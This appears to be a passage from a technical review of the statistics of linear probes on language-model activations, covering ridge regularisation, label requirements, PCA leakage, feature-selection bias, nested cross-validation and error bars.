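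$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\mu+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}}\right)$$

The trace of $\Sigma^2$, the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions, replaces $d$. Suppose the noise has variance 1 along $\mu$ and 49 other directions, and variance 0.01 along the remaining 4,046. The sum is then about 50 instead of 4,096, so the probe behaves almost as if it had 50 weights, and 100 examples give 97% accuracy instead of 72%.

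Uneven variance can also do harm. The variances are squared before they are summed, so one noisy direction with a variance of 100 adds as much to the sum as 10,000 directions with a variance of 1, and a mean-difference probe cannot give that direction less weight to compensate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the training data helps if the excess variance is in single coordinates. If it lies along a direction that combines several coordinates, the probe needs a correction for the full covariance, like the one Marks and Tegmark added to the difference of means. A small sample gives a poor estimate of that covariance, which is one of the problems ridge addresses.

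### What the ridge penalty does

A logistic probe's loss has no minimum when a hyperplane separates the training examples. Each example then has a positive margin $m_i$, which is its score with the sign reversed for false statements, and the loss is the sum of $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten leaves the hyperplane where it was but makes every margin ten times larger. An example whose margin rises from 1 to 10 contributes 0.00005 to the loss instead of 0.31. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and the software stops only when it reaches its tolerance or its iteration limit, so two programs can return different probes from the same data.

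With the penalty $\lambda|w|^2$, lengthening the weights eventually adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so a finite solution exists as long as both classes appear in the training data. With a very small $\lambda$, the weights are still long, and the examples closest to the boundary largely determine them, since the other examples already have almost no loss.

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink and, with balanced classes, every predicted probability $p_i$ moves towards one half. At the minimum of the penalised loss, $2\lambda w=\sum_i(y_i-p_i)x_i$. Setting each $p_i$ to one half, with $n/2$ examples in each class, gives

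$$w\approx\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i\left(y_i-\tfrac12\right)x_i=\frac{n}{8\lambda}\,(\hat\mu^+-\hat\mu^-)$$

where $\hat\mu^+$ and $\hat\mu^-$ are the class means in the training data. A heavily penalised logistic probe is thus a difference-of-means probe with very small weights. By choosing $\lambda$, the researcher chooses a point between this probe, which gives every example equal influence, and one that depends mainly on the hardest examples.

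In some idealised cases, very strong regularisation works best. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for two Gaussian clouds of equal size, the best ridge penalty is infinite at every sample size. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which no direction has far more variance than the rest, and finds that the averaging probe outperforms both ridge and a probe that fits the training data exactly. Real activations do have such directions, and a moderate penalty usually works best for them.

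Ridge regression shows why. Consider one principal direction at a time, and let $s_j^2$ be the sum of squares of the centred training activations along direction $j$. Ridge multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along that direction by

$$\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=10$, a direction with $s_j^2=1{,}000$ keeps 99% of its weight, and a direction with $s_j^2=1$ keeps 9%. The least-squares weights are least reliable in directions of the second kind, because the data barely vary there. PCA also favours high-variance directions, but more crudely, since it keeps some directions whole and drops the others. According to *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), ridge has a statistical justification in regression if the true weights are many small random effects. In classification it is only a heuristic for a badly estimated covariance, so theory is less useful for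 choosing $\lambda$ and the researcher has to try several values.

A heavy penalty can ruin R squared and leave AUROC intact. Suppose a probe for city population makes well-scaled predictions with an R squared of 0.81. Now shrink each prediction until it is only 5% as far from the mean as before. If $c$ is the remaining fraction, R squared becomes

$$0.81\,(2c-c^2)$$

which is 0.08 for $c=0.05$. The correlation between predictions and labels is still 0.9, and the AUROC for telling large cities from small ones has not changed. A researcher who saw only the R squared might conclude that the model knows next to nothing about population, when the predictions just need to be multiplied by 20. Fitting that single factor on validation data fixes the problem. In practice a heavy penalty also rotates the direction, which can move AUROC either way, but the shrinking alone cannot.

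Accuracy can be similarly misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the training statements are true, a heavily penalised logistic probe gives every statement a probability of being true close to 0.9. It therefore classifies them all as true, even if it ranks the true statements above the false ones.

### The error peak near n = d

Without a penalty, more data can make a regression probe worse. Suppose the activations are independent standard normal numbers in $d$ dimensions and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If there are more examples than dimensions, the expected squared error of least squares exceeds the unavoidable noise by

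$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

For $d=4{,}096$, the excess is $0.11\sigma^2$ with 41,000 examples, about $\sigma^2$ with 8,192, and $40\sigma^2$ with 4,200. When $n$ equals $d$, exactly one weight vector reproduces every training label, including its noise. The training activations hardly vary along some directions, so fitting the noise there requires very large weights, which make predictions on new examples very inaccurate.

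With fewer examples than dimensions, standard software returns the shortest of the weight vectors that fit perfectly. The error due to noise is then $\sigma^2 n/(d-n-1)$. For $d = 4{,}096$, this is $42\sigma^2$ with 4,000 examples but only about $\sigma^2$ with 2,048. The error from directions that the examples do not cover shrinks steadily as $n$ grows. Unless the signal is very strong, increasing the number of examples from 2,048 to 4,000 therefore makes the probe much worse. The error falls again with still more examples, and this rise and second fall is called double descent. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak by limiting the weights along directions that hardly vary. Without a penalty, a learning curve can show a failure at around 4,000 examples that is not evidence about the language model.

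### Tuned and fixed penalties

Gao and colleagues measured how much the choice of penalty matters on real activations. They used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets of human-written text. They split each dataset five times into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data. Their method, RAPTOR, tries 100 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, keeps the one with the best validation accuracy, and refits the probe on the training and validation data together. They compared it with a probe that used a fixed penalty, equivalent to the default in the software library scikit-learn, and with a mean-difference probe. The table gives the test accuracy of each method for Qwen2.5-7B at the layer that did best in validation.

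| Dataset | Tuned ridge | Fixed ridge | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.6% | 93.2% | 92.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 92.2% | 90.9% | 85.3% |
| True and false facts (CounterFact) | 81.5% | 75.2% | 78.3% |
| Hate speech | 75.2% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Common claims | 73.4% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

Across all 36 combinations of model and dataset, tuning gained 3.08 percentage points over the fixed penalty at the best layer, and 3.52 points on average over all layers. It gained almost nothing on the easy city statements and about six to eight points on the three hardest datasets. The mean difference also beat the fixed penalty on those three datasets, which suggests that the default penalty is far too weak there. On sarcasm, the mean difference was clearly the worst of the three methods, so a heavy penalty isn't a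 safe default either. The best penalty can also change when the test texts differ in style from the training texts.

Gao and colleagues also measured how stable the direction is. They dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times for each of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.90 with a tuned penalty, 0.81 with the fixed penalty and 0.99 for the mean difference. Any two of the reduced samples share most of their examples, so probes fitted to entirely separate samples would have less similar directions, as in the Gaussian example.

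Their theory, which assumes Gaussian data, predicts that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions, $n/d$. They tested this by varying $n$ in 12 settings and, using the penalty that fitted best in each, found a median correlation of 0.90 between predicted and actual accuracy. This is good evidence for the predicted shape of the learning curve. But they kept $d$ fixed within each setting, so the test can't show whether accuracy depends on the ratio or just on the number of examples. A comparison of models with different widths is more informative on that point.

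### How many labels a probe needs

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten training-set sizes from 32 to a million labelled examples. The six tasks were judging truth and detecting sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). They built the examples in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, because a probe can score well on many public datasets from vocabulary alone. Each task had a fixed test set of 36,000 examples.

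Wu and Wei compared two designs. One is a logistic probe on the last token at one layer, with the layer and one of eight ridge penalties chosen for each run. The other, CC++, is a streaming probe from earlier work that reads every layer and scores every token. They define probe error as $E=1-\text{AUROC}$. With a million labels, it falls as a power of model size:

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. For CC++ on the truth task in the seven Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 14%. No model is more than 0.012 from the fitted line. The second law describes how the error approaches this floor as the number of labels, $D$, grows:

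$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}$$

The fraction starts at 1 with no labels, when the probe is at chance, and shrinks towards 0. With $B=3{,}400$, the law implies an AUROC for the 7B model of about 0.68 from 1,000 labels, 0.86 from 10,000 and 0.90 from a million. Because labels and size enter as $D\sqrt N$, a model four times as large should need half as many labels to get the same share of the way to its floor.

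The second law fits less closely than the first. Its typical (root-mean-square) error over the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements is 0.030 in AUROC, and the worst is 0.115. The typical error is 0.015 to 0.021 in the other four families, and 0.025 to 0.045 across the six tasks. The last-token probe improves more gradually, so Wu and Wei added an exponent to the label term, which gave a typical error of 0.025 on Qwen2.5. When they fitted the laws to the smaller models of a family, the predicted error for the next size up was within 0.02 of the measured one in 72% of cases. Some of the measured errors are only about 0.05, so a difference of 0.02 can be large in relative terms. The first law came within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would do as well as the last.

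The constant $B$ also has to be fitted separately for each family and task. On Qwen2.5 it ranges from 111 for prompt injection to 3,427 for truth, so no single number of labels is enough for every concept. The measured requirements for CC++ show how wide the range is:

| Task | 7B, AUROC 0.80 | 7B, AUROC 0.90 | 72B, AUROC 0.80 | 72B, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 920 | 32 or fewer | 120 |
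| Prompt injection | 250 | 8,200 | 34 | 1,300 |
| Sycophancy | 870 | 3,000 | 280 | 780 |
| Policy violation | 2,600 | 220,000 | 1,100 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 5,000 | not reached | 540 | 20,000 |
| Truth | 6,200 | not reached | 480 | 2,900 |

These results suggest that the number of dimensions alone does not determine how many labels a probe needs. Activations have 896 dimensions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 in the largest, yet the last-token probe gets halfway to its floor with 1,788 labels on the smallest and 15 on the largest. In the Gaussian example, a wider activation with the same $|\mu|$ would need more examples. In the larger models, true and false statements must therefore be further apart, or the noise must be concentrated in fewer directions. Comparing the two designs on one model does show that a probe with more weights does worse when labels are scarce. On the 72B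 model, CC++, which has 655,360 weights, trails the last-token probe by 0.28 in AUROC at 32 labels but takes the lead at 10,000.

The variety of the examples also matters. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* measured learning curves over 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, mainly on Gemma-3-27B. Probes achieved half of their eventual gain after a median of 22 examples for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for detecting harmful replies, and 164 for detecting whether a reply follows the user's instruction. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test conversations, the median was 7 to 11 for all three concepts.

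The difference came from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, while the equivalent score for instruction following was 0.80. Instruction following covers several distinct failures, such as refusing without reason and contradicting a document the user supplied, and training on one does little to help a probe detect the others. The totals exclude the 290 to 1,908 real labelled conversations per concept that the study used to decide when to stop training, so the study does not show that 22 labels are enough to build a monitor.

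A study that compares two probes, for example at two layers, needs enough data to tell their scores apart, which can be much more than either probe needs to work. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes running a small pilot to estimate how many further examples the comparison will need.

### Low scores and inflated scores

Having few training examples makes a probe worse and does not raise its expected accuracy on a clean test set, meaning one that is independent of the training data and unused until every choice was final. In the Gaussian example with $|\mu|=2$, expected held-out accuracy is below 97.7% at every sample size, and with $\mu=0$ it is 50% at every sample size. People often dismiss a good probe result because it comes from 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, but this objection is mistaken if the test set is clean.

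A small test set makes the score vary more by chance, in both directions. If the labels are random, a probe tested on 40 statements will score 65% or more about one time in 25. The average score will be too high only if something favours the lucky results. A researcher might fit a probe at each of 40 layers and report the best test score, or choose $\lambda$ on the test data. The test set might contain near-copies of training statements. Publication can also favour lucky results, if only the small studies with high scores are published. All of this selection inflates scores more when samples are small, because the scores vary more by chance.

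A clean score from a small training sample is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how well a linear probe can separate the classes in the model's representations. In the Gaussian example, a probe trained on 200 statements gets 79%, although the right direction would classify 97.7% of new statements correctly.

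## Dimensionality reduction, feature selection and leakage

A researcher with 200 statements and 4,096 activation values per statement often reduces the number of values before fitting a probe, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researcher keeps the first $k$ directions, called components, and replaces each activation with its $k$ coordinates along them. This can improve a probe by removing noisy directions, but it can also remove the concept itself. PCA doesn't use the labels, but if the test examples help determine the components, the probe's accuracy on those examples is no longer a true held-out score.

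### What PCA removes

PCA helps most near the error peak, where the probe has no penalty and there are about as many examples as dimensions. With 4,200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the excess error was about $40\sigma^2$. If the researcher keeps 64 components, and the label depends on nothing outside them, the same formula gives

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{64}{4{,}200-64-1}\approx 0.015\,\sigma^2$$

A ridge probe with a well-chosen penalty gets most of this benefit without PCA, which then mainly saves computing time.

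PCA can discard the direction that encodes a concept, because it ranks directions by variance and the concept's direction may vary very little. Suppose activations have only two directions. The first encodes a nuisance such as text length, with a variance of 100 and no relation to the label. True statements lie at +1 and false ones at −1 along the second, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, so its total variance is 1.09. PCA with one component keeps only the first direction, which holds 98.9% of the variance. A probe on that component scores 50%, while a probe on the dropped direction would score $\Phi(1/0.3)$, or 99.96%.

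Ridge does much better here. With 200 training examples, the sum of squares along the low-variance direction is about 218, so a penalty of $\lambda=10$ keeps 96% of the weight on that direction. Dividing each column by its standard deviation before PCA only partly fixes the problem. If the two directions are two columns of the table, the first component then mixes them equally, and a probe on it scores about 82%.

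*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, by Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), provides some evidence on how often this happens in real models. They trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in two datasets, 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. For most of the analysis they kept 64 components. To check that this didn't make the probes worse, they compared difference-of-means probes in the 64-component space with the same probes in the full space. The AUROC differed by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

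They did not repeat the comparison for their logistic and support-vector probes. They argued instead that the components after the 64th could add little, because the 64th explains well under 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less. This argument is weak because a direction with little variance can still hold the relevant information. In the two-direction example, the dropped direction had 1.1% of the variance and all of the information. The small shares of thousands of later components can also add up.

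The difference of means is also the probe least likely to lose accuracy when PCA drops directions, because it ignores how little noise a direction has. For example, a direction in which the classes lie at +0.1 and −0.1 with noise of 0.03 separates them almost perfectly by itself, but it moves the difference-of-means score by only 0.02 either way, which is easily lost among directions with larger variance. A logistic probe can give such a direction a large weight, so dropping it can hurt that probe more. In Yao and colleagues' results, the logistic probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions, against roughly 0.8 for the difference of means, so they were already using more than the gap between the means. The 64 components may well have been enough for the logistic probes too, but the check doesn't establish this. The simplest way to find out is to choose the number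 of components using validation data, with "all of them" as one of the options.

### Fitting PCA before the split

If the researcher runs PCA on all 200 statements before setting 40 aside for testing, the test activations help determine the components, even though the test labels do not. With few examples and many dimensions, components fit the examples that produced them better than they fit new ones. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the 199 components of 200 statements would reproduce those statements' activations exactly but retain only about 5% of the squared length of a new statement's activations. The test statements are therefore no longer representative of new statements, and the score on them can be inaccurate.

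Statisticians long regarded unsupervised preprocessing before the split as safe. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman say that a researcher may screen features by their variance before the split, because the screening ignores the labels and so gives no feature an unfair advantage. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that such preprocessing can still bias the cross-validation estimate upward or downward.

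Their main example is close to the textbook's. They simulated data with 100 or 1,000 features, kept the eight with the highest variance across the training and validation examples together, and fitted a linear regression. The validation error was *higher* than the error on new data. This can happen because a feature may be selected partly for an extreme value in a validation example, which the regression then multiplies by a badly estimated weight. In one setting with 20 to 25 training examples, the regression had a higher average validation error than a model that always predicts zero, but a lower average error on new data. In another example, which merges rare categories before the split, the bias changed sign depending on the amount of noise or the size of the validation set.

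The bias usually shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows, though Moscovich and Rosset construct an artificial procedure for which it never does. It can also grow with the number of features. In a simplified version of their main example, with one feature kept and one validation example, it approaches $p/n$ for $p$ features and $n$ training examples. The label in this model is a weighted sum of all $p$ features, so its variance is about $p$. Even when $p$ is in the thousands, as it is for activations, the bias is only about $1/n$ of that variance, or half a percent with 200 training examples.

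They did not test PCA, but they cite a 2015 study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which running PCA before splitting the data made the cross-validated error too low. They also looked at 20 papers in *Science* that had cross-validated a predictive model. Seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first, one of them with PCA.

The practice is easy to find in work on language models. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) fitted PCA to a model's activations on all 12,200 words in their data before dividing the sentences into folds. They then trained a separate ridge probe for each of 30 people to predict that person's electrical brain response to a word from the model's activation for it. One of their controls happens to test for leakage. It replaced the 50 principal components with 50 random directions, which can't leak because they don't depend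 on the data. For one measure of brain activity, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual values went from 0.183 to 0.179, so leakage from PCA can't explain much of that result.

So this leak is probably small for most probing studies with hundreds of examples or more, but there is no good reason to accept it. The researcher can compute the column means and the components from the training examples alone and apply them unchanged to the test examples, repeating this in every fold. Standard software does this automatically if PCA is a step in the model rather than run beforehand. Because language model activations on unlabelled text are easy to collect, the researcher can also fit PCA to thousands of other texts without using the test examples.

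### Selection that uses the labels

Choosing features by their relation to the label does far more damage. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example, with 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 features that are pure noise, so any classifier's true error rate is 50%. Using all 50 cases, they pick the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels. They then cross-validate a classifier on those 100 features and get an average error of 3%.

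Cross-validation fails here because every case has already influenced which features remain. Over 50 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the 100 most correlated of 5,000 noise features all have correlations above about 0.33 in absolute value. These correlations come from all 50 cases, including those later used for testing, so the selected features tend to correlate with the labels in any held-out fold.

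An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake on a larger scale. A 40-layer model with 4,096 numbers per activation has 163,840 columns for each statement at a given token. The researcher might use all 200 statements to select the 100 columns most strongly correlated with truth, then cross-validate a probe on those columns. If the labels came from coin tosses and the columns were independent, the selected columns would typically have a correlation of 0.26 with the labels. A probe that added up the 100 columns, each with the appropriate sign, would classify over 99% of the held-out statements correctly. Real columns are correlated with one another, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

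Published cancer research contained errors of this kind. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) re-examined two well-known datasets, one of 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes each and one of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each. Earlier work had reported that three genes could classify the samples with an error of 6.5% for colon tissue and zero for leukaemia. When Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the gene selection within each training split, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%, so the genes did carry information, but less than the earlier papers had reported.

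They then shuffled the colon labels, so that any relationship between genes and labels was due to chance. When they selected genes using all the data, the cross-validated error was still close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight. When they selected genes inside each fold, the error was 40% to 45%, roughly what guessing gives when 40 samples are tumours and 22 are normal.

Neuroscientists call this problem "double dipping", which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* as selecting data and then analysing the selection with the same data. They demonstrated it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently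 between any two conditions. They only then split the data, training a linear classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy.

They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels using only the training data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. The original analysis had therefore greatly exaggerated a real effect of object type and shown an equally convincing effect of task that did not exist.

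Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that selecting voxels is a crude way of setting weights, since every voxel left out gets a weight of zero. Selecting them on all the data is therefore the same error as reporting a classifier's accuracy on its own training data, which brain-imaging researchers know to avoid. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that those papers were wrong, since the main claim often did not depend on the flawed analysis and many of the distortions may have been small.

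### How the bias depends on sample size

These demonstrations each use one or two datasets. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of validating a classifier at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. Their data had 50 features of pure noise and two classes of equal size. They selected a subset of the features, tuned the classifier's settings, and ran the whole analysis 50 times at each sample size. One version selected ten features using a simple test of each one, then fitted a logistic regression. The other used a more elaborate selection method and a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

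The study uses "K-fold cross-validation" to mean selecting features and tuning settings on all the data, then cross-validating the result. This gave accuracies well above the chance level of 50%. The excess was largest in small samples and still visible at a sample size of 1,000. A train/test split and nested cross-validation, which both keep the test examples out of selection and tuning, stayed at chance. Their accuracy differed significantly from 50% at only 3.5% of the sample sizes, about as often as expected by luck.

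Two further variants test selection and tuning separately. When only the feature selection used the test examples, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size for both classifiers. When only the tuning used them, the support vector machine was above chance at 56% of the sample sizes and logistic regression at 2%. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in a study that relies less on feature selection. Still, the result fits the idea that a choice creates more bias when it gives the analyst more freedom. Tuning the penalty on a logistic probe varies only one number, whereas picking ten features out of 50 allows about ten billion combinations.

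They also ran the comparison on data in which the classes differed, shifting ten of the 50 features by half a standard deviation in one class. No classifier could exceed 78.5% accuracy on such data. The estimates from nested cross-validation and the train/test split rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 examples. The K-fold estimate was higher throughout and was often 100% with fewer than 60 examples, so the classifier would appear to do best with the least data if judged by K-fold alone.

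Faulty validation may also have inflated accuracies in published research. In 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Selective publication could produce the same pattern, so the survey alone doesn't show how much of it came from faulty validation. In the simulations, nested cross-validation was unbiased even at the smallest sample sizes, so small samples alone don't cause the bias.

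### Settings are selections too

Few probing studies pick individual columns by their correlation with the label, but most choose a layer, a token position, a penalty and perhaps a number of components, usually by taking whatever gives the best score. These choices also use the labels. With 40 layers, two token positions, three numbers of components and six penalties, the researcher has 1,440 candidate probes. Many are near-copies of each other, so the effective number is smaller, but if the researcher picks the best one by its test accuracy, that accuracy will still overstate how well the probe does on new examples.

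The bias from such choices is usually milder than in the gene studies. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes two forms of bias. In the severe form, researchers use the complete dataset to search for candidate sets of genes. In the milder form, they find the candidates using only the training data, then use the validation data to choose between them. Reporting the test accuracy of the best layer introduces the milder form, because the researcher fits the probe for each layer without the test examples and uses them only to choose the layer.

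Several small selections can add up, as in Subramanian and colleagues' brain study. They chose the ridge penalty from six values using the first fold, which they also used as one of the five test folds. They tried eight layers, each with two different numbers of components, and reported most results for "the best configuration", layer 24 with 50 components. These choices are unlikely to overturn their main finding, because the individual probes' correlation of 0.183 was nine times that of a single probe for everyone, and their scores rose steadily with depth instead of jumping at a single layer. In a study with a small effect and a few hundred examples, similar choices could change the conclusion.

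A researcher can avoid some selections by fixing choices such as the layer beforehand. Marks and Tegmark located a promising layer and token by copying activations between runs. Choosing them this way does not inflate held-out accuracy as long as the probe's test set excludes the statements used in that experiment. Using a layer from an earlier study on other data does not inflate it either.

### Nested cross-validation

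When data are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation allows the researcher to try many settings and still get a fair score. For the 200 statements it works as follows:

1. Write down the candidate settings and the measure of success. Divide the statements into five outer folds of 40.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Nothing in it may influence any step before step 6.
3. Divide the remaining 160 statements into five inner folds of 32.
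4. For each candidate and each inner fold, compute the column means, any rescaling, the PCA and any feature selection from the other 128 statements. Fit the probe on those 128 and score it on the 32.
5. Choose the candidate with the best average inner score. Redo everything with its settings, from the column means to the probe's weights, on all 160 statements.
6. Apply the finished probe to the 40 statements set aside, and save its predictions.
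7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds, and compute the accuracy from all 200 saved predictions.

The procedure requires the researcher to use only a training part for anything computed from the data, and the inner comparison for any choice based on scores.

| Choice | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| List of candidate settings, measure of success, outer folds | Before any fitting |
| Column means, rescaling, PCA directions | Recomputed in every training part, inner and outer |
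| Columns selected by their relation to the label | Recomputed in every training part, inner and outer |
| Layer, token position, number of components, penalty | Picked by average inner score |
| Threshold for calling a statement true | Set from inner predictions |
| Reported accuracy | Outer folds only |

With 1,440 candidates, this takes 36,005 probe fits, 25 for each candidate plus one final fit for each of the five outer folds. Most of the fits take a fraction of a second, and the language model runs only once per statement because the researcher saves the activations at the start.

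As in ordinary cross-validation, the score describes the procedure rather than any one probe, and here the five probes from the outer rounds may also use different layers and penalties. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the researcher's own model. A nested accuracy of 88% therefore means that using this procedure to choose and fit a probe on about 160 such statements gives, on average, about 88% accuracy on new ones. It does not mean that layer 15 scores 88%. If the five rounds pick layers 14, 15, 15, 16 and 15, a claim about the middle of the network has some support, but if they pick 3, 15, 22, 31 and 38, the data don't show which layer is best, even if the accuracy is high.

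Someone who needs a single probe, such as a monitor, can run the inner comparison once on all 200 statements and keep the best one. The nested score is then a reasonable, slightly conservative estimate of its accuracy, because the final probe has more training data than the five that produced the score.

Nested cross-validation only protects against bias from choices automated within its inner loop. If a researcher sees a disappointing outer score, rewrites the prompt template, drops some awkward statements and runs everything again, the outer folds have become validation data. An unbiased score then requires new statements, which are easy to write if the dataset consists of templated sentences about cities. With tens of thousands of labelled examples, nesting is unnecessary because a single split into training, validation and test sets leaves enough data in each part.

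## Error bars and chance level

Nested cross-validation makes a held-out score right on average, but a score from a few dozen test examples can still be well above or below the probe's true accuracy by luck. Whether a score of 65% is evidence that the probe beats chance depends on how large that error is likely to be. Luck matters even more when a researcher reports the best score from many layers.

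### The binomial standard error

If a fitted probe has a true accuracy of $p$ and the researcher tests it on $n$ independent statements, the number of correct answers varies like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy is the binomial standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

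For the probe that classified 36 of 40 test statements correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/40}$, or 4.7 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 81% to 99%. This interval is inaccurate for small samples and for scores near 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard correction, is more accurate. The table gives the Wilson interval for a measured accuracy of 90%.

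| Test examples | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 90% | 95% interval around a measured 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 points | 4.7 points | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many test examples. Extra training examples don't reduce it at a given accuracy, so a probe trained on a million statements and tested on 40 has the same standard error as any other probe with that accuracy on 40 test statements.

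The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent. If the 40 statements are 20 pairs about the same cities, and the probe always gets both statements in a pair right or both wrong, there are only 20 separate outcomes. The standard error at 90% accuracy is then 6.7 points.

AUROC has no equally simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw examples from the test set with replacement until they have a new set of the same size, recompute the AUROC, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used the bootstrap in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* for probes that detect false medical statements. Their test set had one correct and one incorrect answer for each of 100 facts. They drew whole facts instead of single answers,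 because treating the two answers as independent would make the interval too narrow.

An AUROC can be very uncertain if one class is small. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) re-examined models that predict which chemical compounds are biologically active. In one test fold with 29 active and six inactive compounds, a neural network's AUROC was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.86. The average over three such folds was 0.57 with a standard error of 0.05, which looks far more precise than the individual folds justify.

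### Cross-validation errors in brain decoding

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far cross-validated accuracy is from true accuracy in brain imaging. For real scans, Varoquaux used earlier experiments in which a classifier was cross-validated on one half of the data and then tested on the other half. Compared with accuracy on the other half, the cross-validated score was at least 10 points too high in 5% of cases and at least 10 points too low in another 5%. In a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from scans, each entry was scored on two test sets of about 30 people, and the two scores often differed by as much as 15 points.

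Simulations gave similar results. Varoquaux drew two classes from overlapping Gaussian clouds, set so that a linear classifier would reach 75% accuracy, and compared each cross-validated score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new samples. The table shows the range that contained 90% of these differences, next to the range a researcher would infer from the spread of scores across folds.

| Samples | Leave-one-out, actual | Leave-one-out, from folds | 50 random splits, actual | 50 random splits, from folds |
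|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

Error bars calculated from the spread across folds are too small because the usual formula treats the folds as independent experiments. With 50 random splits of 100 samples, the same samples are tested repeatedly, so each further split shrinks the calculated error without adding data. If a probing paper reports "88% ± 1%" over random splits, the true uncertainty may be several times larger.

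The errors were very similar when Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which needs no training. Most of the error therefore comes from having few test samples, and a better classifier or cross-validation scheme cannot remove it. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux collected was 89.

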